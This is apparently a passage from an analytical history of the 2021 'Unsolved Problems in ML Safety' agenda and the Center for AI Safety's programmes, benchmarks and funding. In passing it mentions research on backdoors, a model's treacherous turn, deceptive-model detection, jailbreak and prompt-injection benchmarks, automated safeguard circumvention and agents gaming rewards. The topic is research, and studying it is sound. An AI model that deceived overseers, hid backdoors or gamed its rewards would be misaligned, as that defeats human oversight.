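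Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, restated the four areas for researchers in similarly open terms. They listed eight speculative hazards, among them AI weapons, deception, and a humanity so dependent on machines that it can no longer govern itself. They also extended the risk formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the formula would then have no finite answer. That result reflects the idea that nobody recovers from extinction, and doesn't estimate how likely extinction is.

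The paper's measure of reliability in "nines" is more useful for research. A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. For most products, an extra nine eventually isn't worth the cost, but it remains worthwhile when a failure would be a permanent catastrophe. If the chance of such a catastrophe is a constant 1% a year, the average wait is 100 years, and cutting the chance to 0.1% raises the wait to 1,000 years. However, by the rule of thumb for tests that find no failures, each extra nine also takes ten times as much testing to demonstrate.

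Hendrycks and Mazeika also asked researchers to watch for capabilities externalities, in which safety research makes models more capable in general. Training a model on user preferences, which may look like alignment, can also make it more capable because users prefer smarter models. Similarly, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a higher anomaly-detection score may only reflect a better classifier. Researchers should therefore report both accuracy and anomaly detection, and show that safety improved more than the gain in accuracy would predict. The 2021 paper used the same rule to select problems, and this test applies it to individual results.

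### Objections and replies

Hendrycks's explanation leaves him open to the criticism that he gave the researchers he wanted to recruit only part of the motive and told the rest to a newsletter's readers. But he did so publicly and soon after the paper appeared, and a good backdoor detector is useful whatever motivated its inventor. That defence is weaker against the practical objection that researchers can't judge the importance ratings, which depend on permanent catastrophes, without an argument that such catastrophes are plausible.

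Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that outsiders need to understand the community's culture to evaluate its factual claims, because the culture fuses those claims with moral convictions. They study the community as a whole, but a paper that leaves its convictions mostly implicit makes this harder. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about intellectual monoculture from their study and recommends public documentation that outsiders can challenge.

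Yet Hendrycks's plan was partly a remedy for uniform thinking in the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths by building an intellectual world of their own. People who join a field for its interesting problems need not share its founders' beliefs, and they can tell the founders when a method doesn't work.

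Another objection is that solving today's problems may do little to prevent catastrophic ones. Hendrycks and Woodside raised it themselves about backdoors. The backdoors that researchers plant mostly make a model give the wrong label, while a dangerous system might conceal a complicated plan in a very different way. Likewise, an anomaly detector doesn't help if it notices a rogue system only after the system has become unstoppable. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that planted backdoors are a small-scale version of the treacherous turn that researchers can study before the real thing exists. That is a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't answer the objection.

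The social objection is harder to answer. Months before the agenda came out, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) criticised AI safety for considering social questions only where humanity's survival was at stake. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to defining the field by catastrophic risks or treating it as a branch of safety engineering. They would include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, and judge it on its merits. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* leans towards both of the approaches they reject. By 2025 safety and ethics research were divided enough for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) to examine them as separate silos.

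Writing for computer scientists may also limit what an author can say. Burrell and Metcalf, introducing the journal issue that included the study by Ahmed and colleagues, argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain the field's mainstream publications, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The 2021 paper is a partial counterexample, because its alignment section accuses companies of destroying rainforests, lying about cigarettes and cutting corners on safety, and warns that advanced ML could sharply worsen inequality. But the proposals that follow are technical, since the authors expected most readers to be technical researchers. Competitive pressure is central to their account of the 737 MAX, but none of the paper's twelve problems is about reducing it.

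### One researcher in three

Safety research is still far from the one-third share that Hendrycks hoped for, though much closer than in 2021. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at about 2% of all AI research, using data up to 2023 and a very broad definition. A newer count covers three leading ML conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers made up 31 of the 4,674 papers accepted in 2021 (0.7%). In 2026, without NeurIPS, they made up 999 of 11,979 (8.3%), when a third would have been about 4,000.

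The comparison is rough because Hendrycks was talking about people, not papers, and because a language model sorted the papers from their titles and abstracts alone. The model put truthfulness and reliability in a separate category. The 2021 agenda includes both, so the share would be higher under its definition.

Much of the growth has come from outside the established safety organisations, as Hendrycks wanted. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with about 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked. Citations also suggest that safety research has gained prestige, since ETO found an average of 28 for safety articles and 16 for AI articles in general. But the newcomers have not simply followed the paper's agenda. The largest topic since 2019 is interpretability, and Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter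 that the paper deliberately made no broad call for it.

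## What the Center for AI Safety built on the paper

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* among its own work on its *AI Safety Research* page. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper before he co-founded the centre. This makes the paper's influence hard to measure, because he would probably have favoured similar topics even if he had never published the list. A programme that refers people to the paper, or a document by somebody else that cites it, is better evidence. CAIS's first course, its 2022 workshop and its computing cluster all refer people to the paper.

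### The course and an engineer's criticism

*Introduction to ML Safety* is a free online course for people who already know some machine learning. Hendrycks had been working on it for eight months when CAIS announced it in 2022. In an eight-week version of the syllabus, the 2021 paper is the assigned reading for the first week. After a week on safety engineering, the course covers robustness, monitoring, alignment (under the heading "Control") and systemic safety. The last week is about existential risk.

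Students in a 2022 summer programme called ML Safety Scholars tried out the course. According to the *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, some of them were less interested in safety research afterwards. The organisers were not very concerned, since many students had joined to find out whether the work suited them. Two online groups in 2023 brought in about 100 more people, according to the Center for AI Safety (2023), a small number for a field that Hendrycks thought needed thousands.

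An oil and gas engineer who posts as zeshen took the course and wrote a long review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. Zeshen knew engineering safety but had never worked in ML. Zeshen liked the idea of several layers of defence, but found the boundaries between the four areas fuzzy. The review asked why a model whose goals carry over reliably from training to real use, which sounds like robustness, wouldn't also be aligned. Zeshen also didn't see systemic safety as a separate barrier. Thomas Woodside, who had helped to create the course, replied that parts of it are, such as stopping attackers from stealing secrets or taking over a model.

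Zeshen also objected to a diagram that placed monitoring among the measures that help after an accident. A wet-floor alarm makes a fall less likely, but it doesn't make the injury milder. The objection is fair, and it agrees with the 2021 paper's own wet-floor example.

The most important criticism for the agenda is about scale. Many of the course's methods came from image classification, and zeshen doubted that training a classifier on rotated images would help align a far more powerful system. Woodside agreed, but thought such methods could show what general robustness would require. Zeshen also suspected that some of the work presented as safety research was ordinary capability work. Woodside replied that classifiers trained to resist attacks tend to be less accurate. CAIS later tested zeshen's suspicion on a range of safety benchmarks.

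### Prizes and computing time

CAIS also tried to win over researchers with prizes and prestige, as Hendrycks had planned. A workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained well how their work related to existential risk. The announcement defined ML safety by the four areas and referred readers to the 2021 paper for an overview. The organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top ML conference to explicitly discuss existential risk, a subject the paper had left implicit.

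CAIS then helped host the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition, also at NeurIPS. Trojans, also called backdoors, fall under the paper's problem of hidden model functionality. More than 125 teams made over 3,400 submissions, some in a new track on finding inputs that make language models misbehave. Other researchers had worked on trojans for years, however, and the contest could easily have happened without the paper's agenda.

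The computing cluster is more clearly connected to the paper. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page refers applicants to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* or the course for examples of suitable topics. CAIS opened the cluster in February 2023 to give safety researchers free use of the expensive chips that large models need. By November 2023 it had about 200 users and had supported 32 papers. It supported another 77 papers in 2024, for a total of 109 papers and around 350 researchers, according to the Center for AI Safety (2024).

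Some of these papers closely follow the agenda. One group used ML to detect malicious Android apps, and another built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. Carlini, one of the agenda's authors, helped develop an automatic way to get past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Nobody knows how many of the 109 papers would have appeared without the cluster. In a CAIS survey, 70% of the labs that replied said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without it, but they had good reason to praise the cluster because they used it for free.

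By September 2025, the cluster had 256 Nvidia A100 chips, and CAIS was accepting new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Since then, Schmidt Sciences' choice of grants has probably shaped the cluster's research more than the paper has.

### SafeBench

Schmidt Sciences also paid for SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Its categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications". The last is another name for systemic safety, since the *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* describes it as using ML to address broader risks in how people handle ML systems.

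There were nearly a hundred entries, and the eight winners are listed in a 2025 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The last column of this table gives a rough match with the paper's twelve problems.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests | Nearest 2021 problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether models can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises | Hidden model functionality |
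| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents resist instructions planted in the data they read | Adversarial robustness |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How language models respond to different backdoor attacks | Hidden model functionality |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications | Hidden model functionality |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat text models also work on models that accept images | Adversarial robustness |
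| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a detector can pick out the deceptive model in 324 pairs by looking inside them | Hidden model functionality |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What models know about themselves and their circumstances | Hidden model functionality |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether models can find and correct mistakes in biology lab instructions | Hidden model functionality |

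Six of the eight winners fall under a single problem, and four of those test for a potentially dangerous ability. No winner deals with value learning or proxy gaming, although the paper gave both its top rating for importance. One likely reason is that a hacking exercise has a clear pass mark, while it is much harder to agree on how to score human values. The judges also looked for benchmarks that were easy to evaluate.

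The prizes went to useful work but may not have caused much of it. The American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic were already using Cybench when it won a prize.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that it had "helped initiate and advise" a $20 million fund for AI safety at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that pays for much of the country's academic research. This is the largest sum of money that CAIS connects with its own work.

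The NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is worded much like *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The paper's abstract and the NSF text both open with the points that ML systems are growing rapidly, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings, in that order. The paper's conclusion includes a call for researchers to look beyond accuracy, speed and scalability. The second sentence of the NSF text is a similar statement that safety takes more than "accuracy, efficiency, and scalability", followed by a call for robustness to extreme events and monitoring for unsafe behaviour.

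Given these similarities, somebody who knew the paper probably helped to write the call, and CAIS's account would explain how. But the programme description does not cite the paper or mention CAIS. It names NSF's partners as Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and the related foundation Good Ventures. The evidence for CAIS's role is therefore its own account and the similar wording.

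The programme is also narrower than the paper's agenda. It excludes research on defending systems against adversaries, which is one of the paper's twelve problems, and has nothing like systemic safety. NSF asks every applicant to state precisely what "safe" means for their system and to support the claim with mathematical or experimental evidence. NSF also wouldn't fund projects that improve safety mainly by making a system better at standard tasks, but that exclusion closely follows the paper's thinking.

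NSF planned to spend the $20 million over two years, $10 million in each, if the money was available. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it. NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, about $1 million each. Several of the projects NSF describes concern robots, vehicles or power grids. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison planned to detect unfamiliar data (anomaly detection), and researchers at the University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software on rare but realistic situations. Only a couple of the descriptions mention generative AI.

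### Other users of the four areas

Authors outside CAIS have cited the four areas more often than they have organised their work around them. The survey *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) lists the four areas as related work and calls the fourth "external safety", its name in the paper's early versions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report led by Google DeepMind, credits the paper and summarises all four areas, but divides its own analysis into failures of capability and failures of goals. The paper influenced both works, though fairly weakly.

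Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, went further and used the four areas to structure their discussion of safety. They give no source for the grouping where they introduce it. They use "systemic safety" to cover conventional software security and the social setting of a system, while *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* uses the term for applying ML to reduce dangers. Their review explores the problems chosen by AI2050, a programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and one of the SafeBench judges came from AI2050. The grouping may therefore have spread partly through a small circle of people and funders.

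The reuse of the four areas by Hendrycks and Mazeika doesn't count as adoption, because Hendrycks was repeating himself.

### "Safetywashing" as a test of the selection rule

The 2021 agenda favoured problems that better models won't solve by themselves. Its authors decided which problems those were mainly by argument. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to identify them by measurement instead. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks is a co-author, and most of the other authors were at CAIS.

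They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put every test on the same scale. They then calculated a capability score for each model, a weighted sum of its results, using principal component analysis to find the weights that made the models' scores differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Finally, they checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on each safety benchmark.

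For the last step they used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four models' ranks differ by one, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A positive result means more capable models look safer, and a negative one means they look less safe. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

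| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
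| Calibration error | Realistic levels of confidence | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

More capable models knew more about morality, as measured by ETHICS, but behaved slightly worse in the MACHIAVELLI games. This supports the 2021 paper's comparison with a sociopath, though Ren and colleagues list that comparison among their "dubious intuitive arguments". The contrast also suggests that value learning, as ETHICS measures it, fails the agenda's selection rule, while the problem of turning values into action passes. The finding therefore counts against earlier work by Hendrycks, who was the lead author of ETHICS.

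Whether calibration is a capability, as zeshen had suspected, turned out to depend on how it is measured. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result. Because it also rewards accuracy, it gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A company that reported only its Brier score could therefore present a more accurate model as a better-calibrated one.

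The sample of 26 models is small, and several came from the same families. By the usual approximation, the true figure for Discrim-Eval could be anywhere from about −6% to 64%, so it could fall on either side of the 40% line. The results also describe chat models from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship may have changed since.

A benchmark's high correlation with capability can also be a poor reason to drop a research topic. QuALITY is a set of hard questions that researchers use to study whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model. The stronger model's score was bound to rise with capability, so the rise is little evidence of whether the supervision works. Ren and colleagues criticise the benchmarks for this correlation, but they also treat much of the research that uses them as repackaged capability work, which is a bigger claim than the correlations support.

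A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a problem is important, as the researchers acknowledge. Most of the bias benchmarks had a low correlation, yet the 2021 agenda left fairness to others. The test is more useful for identifying bad benchmarks than for choosing research topics. The researchers' most useful recommendation is the modest one that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability.

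Tests for dangerous abilities have to be interpreted differently. More capable models would be expected to score higher on Cybench, and a higher hacking score means less safety, so capability and safety would be negatively correlated. The 2021 rule was meant to select the problems in which safety gets worse as models become more capable.

### From research to advocacy

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to CAIS, more than 700 researchers and public figures have signed it. They include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The president of the European Commission quoted the statement in full in her annual address, and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

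The statement is unrelated to the four areas, and its approach is almost the opposite of the paper's. It used the word "extinction", which the paper had avoided, to get the attention of politicians and the press. By then, famous scientists were also willing to use the word with Hendrycks, which made it less risky.

CAIS began working on legislation in 2024 through a separate organisation, the CAIS Action Fund. The fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. More than 120 employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, and the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In Washington, the fund by its own account helped to secure $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" left AI policy to other agendas, so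 this work comes from the centre's leaders rather than from the paper.

CAIS's research has also broadened beyond the paper's four areas, though much of its 2024 work still fitted them. That year it released HarmBench, a standard test of whether attacks can make a model misbehave, and a training method called circuit breakers that interrupts harmful outputs. In one contest, it took 20,000 attempts to defeat a model trained this way. Since then CAIS has published a national-security strategy for superintelligence, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and a measure of how much paid remote work AI can do. In October 2025 it published *A Definition of AGI*, whose title uses a term that the 2021 paper had avoided.

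The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) 2026 papers cover political manipulation, deterrence and whether AI systems behave as if they have wellbeing. Its courses have changed in the same direction. The *Work overview* on its site features two introductions to AI safety, one explicitly non-technical, and leaves out the original ML course. But some of the old agenda remains. In September 2026, CAIS released CheatBench, which measures how often AI agents game their rewards, a problem the 2021 paper called proxy gaming.
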